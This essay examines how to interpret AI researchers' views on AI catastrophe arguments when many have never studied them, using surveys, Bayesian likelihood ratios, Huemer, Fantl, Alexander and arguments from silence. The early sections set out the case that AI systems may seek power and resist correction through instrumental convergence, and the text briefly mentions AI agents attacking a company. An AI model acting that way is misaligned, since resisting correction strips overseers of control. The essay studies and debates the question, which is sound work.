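# Researchers who have not studied AI catastrophe arguments: doubters, abstainers or rational dismissers?

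## What non-engagement is, and why it changes the count

An AI catastrophe argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill most people or permanently disempower humanity, usually because it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on such arguments for about two decades, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them to a wider public. Many AI researchers have never studied these arguments, but pollsters and journalists still report these researchers' opinions about the danger as what the experts think.

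This becomes a practical problem when somebody says, "Most AI researchers are not worried." It sounds as if those researchers looked into the matter and found little to worry about, but it could be true even if very few of them had looked. The opposite claim has the same weakness. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the press took this on trust, assuming that whoever makes a technology knows best about it. His complaint applies equally to a calm majority. In both cases, a listener needs to know how the people counted arrived at their opinions.

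Here, engaging with an argument means having read or heard its premises and weighed them. A researcher may have heard that some people expect AI to kill everyone without knowing their reasons, and that does not count as engagement.

### The argument itself

The core argument is that developers will build AI systems that plan and act on their own and surpass people at many tasks. Some of these systems will have goals nobody intended, because people cannot state exactly what they want and cannot easily check what goals a trained system has learned. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and holds resources, so these systems will tend to try to do both. They will therefore resist correction, and one that is capable enough will succeed, after which people cannot regain control.

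Writers on the subject do not all use the same steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, include an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself again and again until it far outstrips people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has no such step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gives six premises about the years up to 2070:

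1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the intended aims will be much harder to build than systems that lack them and still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the systems with unintended aims will seek power over humans in ways that matter.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
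6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

So a researcher who finds runaway self-improvement absurd has rejected one version of the argument but not addressed the other. In Carlsmith's layout, the probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the whole argument holds. Someone who gave every premise 60% would end up just under 5%. Carlsmith's own numbers gave about 5%, an estimate he has since raised.

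Premises three and four rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as self-preservation and resources. For example, a system cannot finish any task once someone has switched it off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts much of this but argues that it falls well short of what the catastrophe argument requires. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help an agent reach many goals, that agents are therefore likely to pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

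Thorstad also responds to a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues about a simplified model of an agent choosing among future states. They showed that if the agent's values are shuffled among the possible outcomes, most shuffles favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, so the shuffled ones do not affect what it does. He gives the example of meeting an old lady at a crossing, whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder. Adding more crimes to the list, he argues, does not make him more likely to commit one. His reply depends on training instilling decent values fairly well. He supports this partly with an exchange in which GPT-4o, given the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, declined to infect people with tumours for research. A chat answer is weak evidence of how a system behaves once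 it has a real task and the means to carry it out. Still, Thorstad identifies the steps he rejects and gives his reasons. Published work of this kind is scarce. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics make their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and seldom in journals.

### Four researchers and one survey box

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Of his 111 respondents, 43% agreed with the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Four invented researchers could all have been among that 43%.

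Ruth has read Carlsmith's report and two replies to it. She accepts the first two premises, doubts the third and rejects the fourth, for reasons similar to Thorstad's. She ticks "agree". Her state is disagreement, because she rejects the argument after engaging with it.

Oskar builds speech recognition software. He once read a summary of the argument and decided that nobody, himself included, could put a sensible figure on the risk. He has no view on whether AI could disempower humanity. But he thinks people who announce large probabilities claim more than they know, and "overstated" seems a fair word for that, so he ticks "agree". On another day he might have ticked the neutral box. He is abstaining, which covers having no view as well as declining to form one.

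Halima has not read the argument and does not plan to. She knows that it ends with AI destroying the world. She reasons that people have predicted the end of the world many times, and that some of those now predicting it sell AI. She ticks "agree" in about three seconds. This is heuristic dismissal, because she rejects the argument using a rule of thumb about arguments, or people, of that kind.

Pete has never come across the argument. The words "catastrophic risks" make him think of chatbots giving bad medical advice, and of films. He thinks newspapers exaggerate most things, so he ticks "agree" as well. Halima at least knows that there is something to reject, whereas Pete is simply ignorant of it and has answered a question about a different subject.

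Halima and Pete both hold unexamined opinions, meaning they have a view on the conclusion but haven't engaged with the argument. So do many worried people. A fifth researcher who ticked "strongly disagree" after seeing a frightening headline wouldn't have examined the argument either. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although most had at best heard the phrase "instrumental convergence". Since 43% agreed that people overstate the risks, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Respondents who call the risks overstated therefore often still think they deserve concern.

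Asking for a number does not separate the four either. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Ruth might reach 5% by multiplying her premises. Oskar might write it because he cannot rule out such an outcome and thinks a blank would look unhelpful. Halima might write it as a polite way of saying no. Some respondents also dislike the question. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, whose answers are in the data, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because Grace's team had asked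 about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

People's stated reasons are a better guide than the boxes they tick, but still an unreliable one. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes two sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects that making a working virus takes far more than a design, because each part must be added at the right point and under the right conditions. Someone could raise Khlaaf's objection without knowing any of the premises behind a prediction of doom, whereas Xing's addresses a particular way AI might kill people. But Khlaaf used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI and may know those premises well, and Xing's microbiology doctorate doesn't show that he has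 considered instrumental convergence. Placing either of them among the four states would require asking what they had read and what they thought of it.

### What an opinion is evidence of

First-order evidence about AI risk concerns the question itself, such as how AI systems behave. Higher-order evidence concerns how well people have judged the question, such as what experts believe. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, an article on Coxon's resignation, contains both. In it, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks claims that more senior employees of AI developers tend to be more concerned, which is higher-order evidence if true. The article also mentions that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over the summer, which is first-order evidence. Someone who cannot judge for herself what the attack implies about future systems has to rely on what experts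 make of it. The claim that most AI researchers are not worried is purely higher-order evidence.

How much such evidence should change anyone's view depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds of the claim after the observation equal the odds before it times this ratio.

Suppose a woman wants bread on a public holiday and thinks there is a 50% chance that the bakery is closed. A neighbour who has just walked past tells her it is closed. He would say this 95% of the time if it were closed and 5% of the time if it were open. The ratio of these two likelihoods is 19, so her odds go from 1:1 to 19:1 and she can be 95% sure. A second neighbour, who has been indoors all day, also says "closed", because shops close on holidays. She already knew it was a holiday, and he would say this 90%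 of the time whether the bakery was closed or open, so his ratio is 1 and her odds don't change. A third neighbour hasn't been out either but knows that this baker hates working on holidays. If he would say "closed" 80% of the time when it is closed and 40% of the time when it is open, his ratio is 2, and his answer raises her probability from 50% to about 67%.

Ruth is something like the neighbour who walked past the shop, though much less reliable, because she cannot observe the future directly. Her tick is still evidence, because she would have been less likely to find a hole in the argument if it were sound. Pete did not know the argument existed, so he would have ticked the same box whether or not it was sound. Oskar's tick is about other people's confidence, so its likelihood ratio on the danger itself, like Pete's, is near 1. Halima is harder to classify. If her rule of thumb is wrong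 about true alarms as often as it is right about false ones, she resembles the man indoors. If it separates true alarms from false ones even moderately well, and the listener has not already applied it, she is closer to the neighbour who knows the baker.

The difference is large for a layperson who defers to experts. Suppose an "agree" tick from a researcher who has engaged with the arguments has a likelihood ratio of 2. A listener who starts at even odds and assumes all four ticks came from people like Ruth, each judging independently, multiplies the odds by 2⁴ = 16 and reaches 94%. If only Ruth's tick is evidence, the listener should reach 67%.

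In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania cites a survey from December 2024 in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania writes that a non-expert can usually trust a consensus, but that there is none here. Because the answers vary so much, the overall result depends heavily on whom one counts. On Field's scale, where 5 is strong agreement that people overstate the risks, industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57.

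If the layperson counts only those who have studied the question, the remaining group has its own bias. Most of Field's safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, and people seldom apply to one unless the danger already troubles them. Before the Harvard event began, its audience gave extinction or disempowerment an average probability of 50.5%, on a question adapted from one to which AI researchers had given 16.2%. The wording and answer format differed a little, but a gap that size suggests that worry draws people to the subject. How to weight the opinions of those who have studied the question against those who haven't is a separate problem.

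Classifying researchers like Halima raises two questions that apply to every kind of evidence about non-engagement: whether a person who dismisses the argument unread is being reasonable, and whether anyone else can learn anything from the dismissal. The neighbour who stayed indoors was reasonable to say that the bakery was closed, but the woman learned nothing from him. Conversely, a researcher may dismiss the worry for a bad reason, such as disliking the people who voice it, yet work so close to the newest systems that he would have stopped dismissing it at the first sign of trouble. His dismissal then gives an outsider some evidence, though he deserves no credit for it.

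## When it is reasonable to reject an argument without examining it

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) offers some support for Halima, who rejected the AI catastrophe argument unread. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes how a book of pseudohistory, Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, convinced him when he was young. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had fallen for it. The replies to the rebuttals won him back, and he changed his mind several more times. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories about the ancient world each seemed practically proven but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At most one of these writers was right, so his conviction had misled him about the others.

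Alexander now believes what archaeology professors believe. If someone shows him a clever argument against their views, he will agree that it makes sense but still refuse to change his mind.

### When conviction is not evidence

He defends this policy, which he calls epistemic learned helplessness, with a point about likelihood ratios. When a reader finds an argument convincing, her only new evidence is that it convinced her. Suppose she began by giving the claim a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. If she would find the case for it convincing 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 2%. If she is a slightly better judge and would be convinced only 60% of the time when the claim is false, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 49, which is about 3%. A good judge who would be convinced only 10% of the time when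 the claim is false has a ratio of 9 and should go to about 16%.

Rejecting arguments without examining them is therefore reasonable only for people who judge such arguments badly, and the same person can judge well in one field and badly in another. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander says that he trusts his own reasoning on most things and sets it aside only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he thinks most people should do so far more often. He also approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and pooled them, because so many medical studies turn out to be wrong.

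An AI researcher is qualified to judge only part of a catastrophe argument. Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build systems with the intended aims, concerns training, which she knows about. Whether humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe is a philosophical question, and she may be no better at judging it than Alexander was at judging Near Eastern history. She could test her judgment as he did, by reading opposing arguments, in this case Carlsmith and then Thorstad. If each convinces her completely in turn, she should go back to her prior. But Alexander discovered that he couldn't judge the history by reading competing arguments about it, and Halima has not yet tried this with AI catastrophe.

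Alexander takes his prior from archaeologists who have spent their careers on the period. An AI researcher who wants to do the same has to decide which experts to rely on.

### Deferring to people who have looked

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is critical thinking epistemically responsible?*, defends deference with more care. He imagines an ordinary person who wants to form a true belief about a public controversy, or at least to avoid a false one. She can adopt the view most experts hold (which he calls credulity), suspend judgment (scepticism), or weigh the evidence and arguments herself (critical thinking, which professors usually recommend).

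Huemer compares ways of forming beliefs, such as trusting experts or thinking an issue through oneself, to measuring instruments. Someone who could use only one instrument would choose one that is right 80% of the time over one that is right 60% of the time, even if the less accurate one were her own eyes. If the experts agree and she thinks the issue through herself, she may reach the same conclusion and gain nothing, disagree and probably be wrong, or remain undecided and miss a true belief she could have had. If the experts are divided, she may also end up undecided, and any firm view she forms is suspect because better-equipped people could not settle the question.

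Huemer argues that a person's own assessment can do harm, even as one more piece of information, because people give their own impressions too much weight. He grants that an ideal reasoner would on average gain from more information.

Huemer's argument supports Halima less than it first appears to. By "experts" he means intelligent, well-informed people who have spent considerable time studying the issue, so a machine-learning professor who has never studied the arguments about AI catastrophe counts as a layperson. If Halima follows Huemer, she should ask what people who have studied the arguments think. Because they disagree sharply, his advice is to suspend judgment, as Oskar does, rather than call the risk overstated.

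The members of a profession cannot all defer to one another. Huemer's case for deferring to experts faces a difficulty, because most philosophers favour critical thinking and a reader who deferred to them would have to reject his paper. He answers that he is writing for those philosophers, who cannot rely on expert opinion until enough of them have judged his argument on its merits. Likewise, a layperson can reasonably defer to AI researchers about catastrophe arguments only if some of them have examined those arguments.

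In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer also makes an exception for cases where the experts have not generally tried to assess the arguments. A layperson may then do best to think for herself. But he has in mind an issue that is not hard to resolve once somebody tries, and few people on either side would describe AI risk that way.

Several philosophers have objected to this approach. Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, points out that a person has to think critically to work out who the experts are and what most of them believe. This is a serious difficulty with AI risk, because people who are already worried about it are more likely to study it. Vaidya adds that a novice sometimes finds a counterexample that an experienced theorist missed. Another paper, *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013), criticizes Huemer for treating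 responsibility as purely individual. That criticism has some force here, because if each researcher sensibly leaves the work to others, the arguments may go unexamined. Levy, a philosopher who would rather improve the information around people than train them in critical thinking, has recently denied that he endorses uncritical deference.

### Rejecting what one already knows to be false

Another philosopher, Jeremy Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, a summary of his 2018 book, defends something bolder. He thinks a person may sometimes disregard an argument even though every step seems compelling and he cannot find the flaw. Fantl's case has three steps:

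1. A person can know that a controversial claim is true even when he faces an argument against it that he cannot fault. Most people cannot say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, yet they know that things move.
2. People should act on what they know. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it.
3. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion.

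Someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone therefore knows that any argument for a conspiracy is misleading, and should disregard it. Fantl says he cannot be faulted for not engaging with the argument. A critic has to show that he did not really know that Oswald acted alone.

Fantl even counts a lack of expertise as an advantage in some cases. An amateur who finds an argument worrying can reflect that it was bound to worry him, because he does not understand its methods. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objects that the amateur should ask what an expert would do in his place, and that an expert who could find no flaw would become less confident. Fantl answers that an amateur who still knows the conclusion is false can presume that an expert would find the mistake. He concedes that the amateur may no longer know the conclusion is false if he learns that an expert looked for a mistake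 and found none.

Fantl's defence applies only to people who know that the danger is unreal. A researcher who gave the median answer of 5% in Grace's survey is hardly claiming to know that, so the defence does not cover her. It could cover someone with a reason strong enough to rule out the whole class of arguments. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without inspecting it, because it would violate the conservation of energy. A researcher who rejects AI catastrophe arguments in the same way needs a comparable reason and should be able to state it.

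The obvious objection to both Fantl and Alexander is that their policies protect false beliefs as well as true ones. Someone who wrongly thinks he knows something will disregard the arguments that could have corrected him, and he may avoid hearing them at all. Fantl accepts that people can misapply his principle. He compares it to the rule that a dish without peanuts is safe for a person with a peanut allergy, which is true but can still lead a cook who has misread a label to serve a dangerous dish. This defends the principle but does not help people tell whether they are misapplying it, and Fantl says that his book offers little advice on that.

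Alexander concedes a similar point. In some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, so people there will refuse to hear it. He also says that people who never learn helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. People who worry about AI can adopt the same policy. A student whose friends all expect AI to end the world can admit that she has no answer to Thorstad's objections and carry on as before.

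People may have reasons to engage with a claim even when they know it is false. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that they can discuss it fruitfully without being willing to change their minds.

### What the reading is worth

A researcher may also leave an argument unread because she has other things to do. Reading has a cost, and it pays only if the following holds:

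(chance the claim is sound) × (chance she would see that it is) × (benefit of finding out) > cost of examining it

Suppose we measure everything in hours of her own work. Carlsmith's report and a couple of replies might take her 10 hours to read. She gives the argument a 2% chance of being sound and thinks she would recognise a sound one 30% of the time. If finding out is worth 500 hours to her, because she could pick a better project, the expected benefit of reading is 0.02 × 0.3 × 500 = 3 hours, so she should do something else. If it is worth 5,000 hours, nearly three working years, the expected benefit is 30 hours and she should read. The break-even point is about 1,670 hours.

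The formula leaves out the harm of being convinced by a bad argument, which is Alexander's concern. Suppose she would fall for an unsound argument 10% of the time and waste 400 hours each time. Her expected loss is 0.98 × 0.1 × 400, or about 39 hours, which is more than the 30 hours she hoped to gain. Someone that easily misled is better off not reading, unless she can discount her own enthusiasm. At these rates, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it should raise her probability that the argument is sound from 2% to only about 6%. That might justify more reading but, with these figures, not a change of project.

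The benefit of examining an argument also depends on who else has examined it. If twenty capable people have already done so and published what they found, a twenty-first researcher adds little, and she can read their conclusions in an afternoon. It also depends on whose benefit she counts. A danger to everyone might be worth a great deal of somebody's time but very little of hers, if she considers only the difference she could make herself.

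High stakes can make an unlikely claim worth examining, but they do not make it more likely. A man leaving his house thinks there is a 2% chance that he left the gas on. He would keep walking if he were going out to post a letter and turn back if he were leaving for two weeks, but the chance is 2% in both cases. Some people mistakenly think an AI catastrophe is more probable because it would be terrible, while others decide it is improbable and wrongly conclude that nobody needs to examine the arguments.

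However, Fantl's second step draws on philosophical work in which whether a person counts as knowing something depends partly on the stakes. The man with the gas might say "I know I turned it off" on his way to the postbox but hesitate to say it on his way to the airport, even though his estimate should be 2% in both cases. If this work is right, people are less entitled to disregard an argument when more depends on it.

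### Claims of enormous stakes

If high stakes can justify examining an argument, anyone can demand an examination by claiming that the stakes are enormous. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's Mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Alexander writes that he has never heard a coherent answer to this problem or met anyone who lives by its conclusion, though he mentions a man who became a religious fundamentalist because of Pascal's Wager, the older argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet.

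Part of the answer is that a claim of high stakes is easy to make. A writer can multiply the supposed benefit by a thousand by adding three zeros. If the reader then thinks the claim a thousand times less likely, the expected benefit is unchanged and the writer has gained nothing by exaggerating. But the reader's probability estimate may not fall as fast as the claimed benefit grows, and most people have no feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

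The second factor in the formula is more useful. The mugger offers nothing to examine, so an hour's thought has almost no chance of revealing whether he is honest, and the whole product is close to zero. But when an argument has separate premises, a reader can attack them one at a time, as Thorstad did. Khlaaf's complaint that scientific claims must be falsifiable amounts to denying that the case for AI catastrophe can be tested this way. If she is right that no evidence could count against the prediction, there is little point in reading about it, however large the stakes, but if she is wrong, the mugging comparison is much weaker.

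A researcher also has limited time. Examining two hundred claims at 10 hours each would take more than a working year, so she has to rank them as well as ask whether each is worth examining. She can reasonably rank a claim low if it looks like crank work or resembles predictions that have failed before. She can also examine a claim in stages. Fifteen minutes with a summary might give her only a 5% chance of recognising a sound argument. Even if she puts the prior probability that the argument is sound at 2%, those fifteen minutes are worth spending whenever recognising a sound argument is worth more than 250 hours to her. The researcher who valued it at 500 hours was right to skip the full reading, but by the same arithmetic she should have spent fifteen minutes on the summary, which is longer than the three seconds Halima spent.

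### Answering "no" every time

Alexander (2022) returned to the subject in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, this time criticizing automatic dismissal. He describes a security guard at a pillow shop that thieves rarely rob. Whenever the guard hears a noise, he assumes it is the wind, and he is right 99.9% of the time. Alexander objects that the shop could replace him with a rock bearing the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS". The essay also describes a doctor who sends every patient home with aspirin and a futurist who denies that any invention will change anything.

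His volcano story shows the mathematics most clearly. An island's volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of the queen's vulcanologists honestly try to read the signs, and the others always report that all is well. If, for example, the honest ones warn of 80% of eruptions but also raise an alarm in 5% of quiet years, they will raise about fifty false alarms over a thousand years and be right about 95% of the time. The others are right 99.9% of the time, and in the story the queen promotes them.

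But she learns only from the honest ones. When they warn her, the chance of an eruption rises from 0.1% to about 1.6%, and when they are calm it falls to about 0.02%. The others would be calm whether or not an eruption was coming, so their calm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her estimate. A vulcanologist who warned her every year would be just as uninformative.

Alexander worries most about what happens when someone consults many such people. A listener who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen asks a group of experts, and they all agree. She becomes 99.999% sure, which multiplies her odds by about a hundred. If they all relied on the same rule of thumb that she had already used, she should have stayed at 99.9%.

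The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that Alexander had been unfair to rules of thumb. A good guard follows his rule until he hears smashing glass or somebody shouting "thief", and then he investigates. If half of all robberies are loud enough to rouse him, seeing him still at his desk halves the odds that thieves are in the building. A researcher who ignores catastrophe arguments but would notice alarming behaviour in the systems she works on is like this guard. A listener has to find out whether she would in fact notice.

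Mowshowitz also doubts that the rules are as accurate as Alexander supposes. If people score the futurist on the probabilities he gives, a single upheaval that he had ruled out ruins his score. A rule's success rate also depends on the claims people apply it to. Rejecting every perpetual motion machine is always right, but Mowshowitz doubts that someone who rejected every odd-sounding Covid treatment would be right even 98% of the time. Anyone who dismisses AI catastrophe by rule of thumb has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that it is more like a perpetual motion machine than an odd-sounding Covid treatment.

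Huemer thought it peculiar that a method could give one person good reason for a belief but give nobody else a reason to hold it. His example is an undergraduate who has studied a question in moral philosophy as carefully as he can and announces his answer. Few professors would adopt it on his word. Halima's case is less puzzling. Suppose she puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% because so many predictions of the end of the world have failed, and she cannot spare ten hours to read about it. That is a reasonable estimate for her to hold. But it gives no new evidence to a listener who has already taken those failures into account, and neither do the estimates of five hundred colleagues who reason the same way. A listener who had never thought of the failures does learn something from her, but his evidence is the failed predictions, which he could have looked up himself.

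## What experts' silence says about an argument

Someone who has never read the AI catastrophe argument can also judge it by how experts have treated it. She reasons that experts would have taken up the argument if it were good, and since most have ignored it, it is probably weak.

Logic textbooks call this an argument from ignorance and often list it as a fallacy. In Bertrand Russell's standard example, nobody can disprove that a china teapot too small to see from Earth is orbiting the Sun, but that is no reason to believe in the teapot. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, assess such arguments by probability and conclude that some are legitimate, while the textbook examples are merely weak. The strength of the inference in a given case depends mostly on who would have spoken up.

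### Who would have told us

A columnist in the Illinois Times considers it reasonable for a sports fan who fears that her team will trade its star player to check the news, find nothing and conclude that he is staying for now. He contrasts this with a conversation in which he mentioned to a friend that extreme global poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard about it by now if it were true.

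The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, took up this way of forming beliefs. His term epistemic coverage refers to how far a person's sources would have found and reported a claim if it were true. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list the five conditions he sets for trusting a silence:

1. There is a source she relies on for this kind of news.
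2. The source would reliably find out whether the claim is true, and would report it.
3. Enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. It has reported nothing.
5. She would have noticed a report.

The fan meets all five conditions. Reporters follow the team daily, they would report a trade within hours, and she reads the sports pages. The columnist's friend probably fails the second condition, because newspapers cover a slow improvement much less thoroughly than a sudden disaster.

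People can easily misjudge whether they would have heard of a relevant argument. Philosophers call a social network that leaves out relevant sources an epistemic bubble, and people inside one seldom notice because they do not hear what they are missing. A machine-learning researcher whose colleagues never mention catastrophe might think she would have heard any serious argument for it. A member of an AI safety group can make the same mistake about rebuttals, assuming he would have heard if somebody had refuted Carlsmith, even though Swoboda and colleagues found that critics seldom write in journals.

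Pedersen and Kallestrup also ask when a lack of evidence for a claim counts as evidence against it. They assume that, for most claims in some domain, a person has evidence for a claim through her source if and only if the claim is true. Suppose she has no evidence that the player has been traded. If he had been, she would have some, so he has not been traded. Since "he has not been traded" is then true, the same principle implies that she has evidence for it. They limit the principle to most claims because sources make mistakes. In December 2012, for example, *Der Spiegel* published an online obituary of the elder George Bush while he was still alive.

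Inferring that a claim is false because experts haven't shown it to be true works for sports news but not for predictions about AI. The inference requires experts to have good evidence for whichever answer is true, and they may have little evidence either way about whether AI will disempower humanity by 2070. Nobody has shown that it will or that people will keep control, so the inference could support either answer. It works better for judging whether an argument is any good, because an expert can find a bad premise now.

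### Silence in numbers

Suppose a listener gives an argument a 20% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that experts have ignored it. She thinks they would ignore a sound argument 30% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.9, or one third, so her odds fall to 1 to 12 and her probability to about 8%. If few experts would have looked at the argument whether or not it was sound, she might instead expect them to ignore a sound one 85% of the time and a weak one 95% of the time. The ratio is then about 0.89, and her probability falls only to about 18%.

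Those two estimates, 30% and 85%, could describe equally able and honest experts. For a sound argument to reach the listener with expert support, three things have to happen:

chance of hearing = (chance that competent people look) × (chance that they recognise it and speak up) × (chance that their report reaches her)

If the chance that anyone looks is 95% and the other two chances are 85% and 87%, the chance of hearing is about 70% and the chance of silence about 30%. If the chance that anyone looks drops to 20% and the other two stay the same, the chance of hearing falls to about 15% and the chance of silence rises to about 85%.

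Good coverage alone does not show that an argument experts have ignored is unsound. In *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (2021), the philosopher Catherine Hundleby argues that coverage can help to justify dismissing surprising claims. She also describes a counterexample that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton used: men usually do not have beards, but it does not follow that a person with a beard is usually not a man. Similarly, even if experts usually take up sound arguments, an argument they have ignored may still be more likely sound than not. Suppose a listener was 90% sure of an argument before learning of the silence, and silence is one third as likely if the argument is sound as if it is unsound. The listener should still be 75% sure.

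Anyone who lowers her estimate because experts are silent must also raise it when she learns that they have taken up the argument. With good coverage, this news has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.1, or 7, and should move her from 20% to about 64%. With poor coverage, the ratio is 3 and should move her to about 43%.

### What people read into a silence

Ordinary people seem to reason about missing data much as a simple Bayesian model predicts. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two experiments in which participants could tell when an absence was probably a coincidence and when it pointed to a pattern.

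People can also keep quiet because they can't honestly say what they would like others to believe. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, suggest that listeners look for this conflict. If a woman accuses her partner of an affair and he says nothing, she will suspect that he cannot truthfully deny it. In their model, a biased speaker says what he believes if it suits his bias. If it doesn't, he lies when accuracy matters little and stays silent when it matters a lot. A speaker with no expertise may have no belief at all, so his silence is much less informative.

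In their first study, 325 British adults read eight short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question on a confidential report into his government's tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament who did not work on finance. He was asked either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or by a journalist in the street. In some versions the question was whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, and in others whether they had worsened its debt. Participants then rated what someone who heard about the exchange should believe.

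Participants took the politician's silence as a bad sign for the reforms, whichever question he ignored. They drew stronger conclusions when he was the minister, and also when he was in parliament. A separate group of 49 people had estimated how biased, expert and constrained such politicians would be, and Young and colleagues used these estimates as inputs to their model. Its predictions explained 98% of the variance in the eight average ratings. Eight averages are not many, but the close fit is impressive because the estimates and the ratings came from different people.

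Young and colleagues' second study, which they ran first, gave messier results. Participants judged whether Carl had done something wrong at work, after his colleague Keith had said nothing when asked. When Keith was Carl's friend, the answers followed the model. When Keith was Carl's enemy, his silence should, according to the model, have counted most in Carl's favour if Keith worked with him every day or was asked at an official enquiry. Instead it counted most if Keith rarely saw Carl at work or was asked at a company party. Young and colleagues suspect that participants expected Keith to be loyal to a fellow employee, but they had not found a way to add loyalty to the model that produced these results. A programming error also ejected some participants partway through, leaving 939 answers out of a possible 1,696.

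AI researchers' careers give them a reason to want AI to be safe. The model therefore implies that if someone asks a researcher about catastrophe in a setting where accuracy matters, and she says nothing when she could have denied the danger, a listener should become more worried rather than reassured. But this applies only to researchers who have a belief about the matter and have been asked about it. Many have never thought about it, and a listener can learn almost nothing from their silence.

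Goldberg has argued that speakers are generally entitled to assume that someone who stays silent does not reject what they have said. By that rule, if AI researchers sit quietly through a talk about catastrophe, the speaker can assume they do not reject her claims. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, replies that no such general rule holds, since silence sometimes fails to communicate assent even in ordinary circumstances. Neither the speaker nor a sceptic would be wise to count the silent researchers as being on their side.

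### The missing model

In an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. He said that people who doubt warnings about Covid or climate change can judge the models and test them against data. As far as he could tell, two decades of serious discussion of AI catastrophe had not produced a single model.

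This argument is stronger than a general appeal to silence because it concerns something specific that ought to exist, a formal model. Economists make their careers by turning informal ideas into models, and one who produced a respectable model of human extinction would attract a lot of attention. If modelling AI catastrophe were both possible and rewarding, somebody would probably have done it, just as somebody would probably have picked up a real banknote from the floor of a busy station.

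In June 2025 Cowen wrote that a critique of *AI 2027* supported his long-standing view that talk of AI doom needs peer review and formal modelling. A group of forecasters had based *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, partly on a numerical model, which a blogger called titotal criticized in detail. According to the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years, however little AI can do at the start. A simple curve with three parameters matched the historical data just as well but gave very different predictions.

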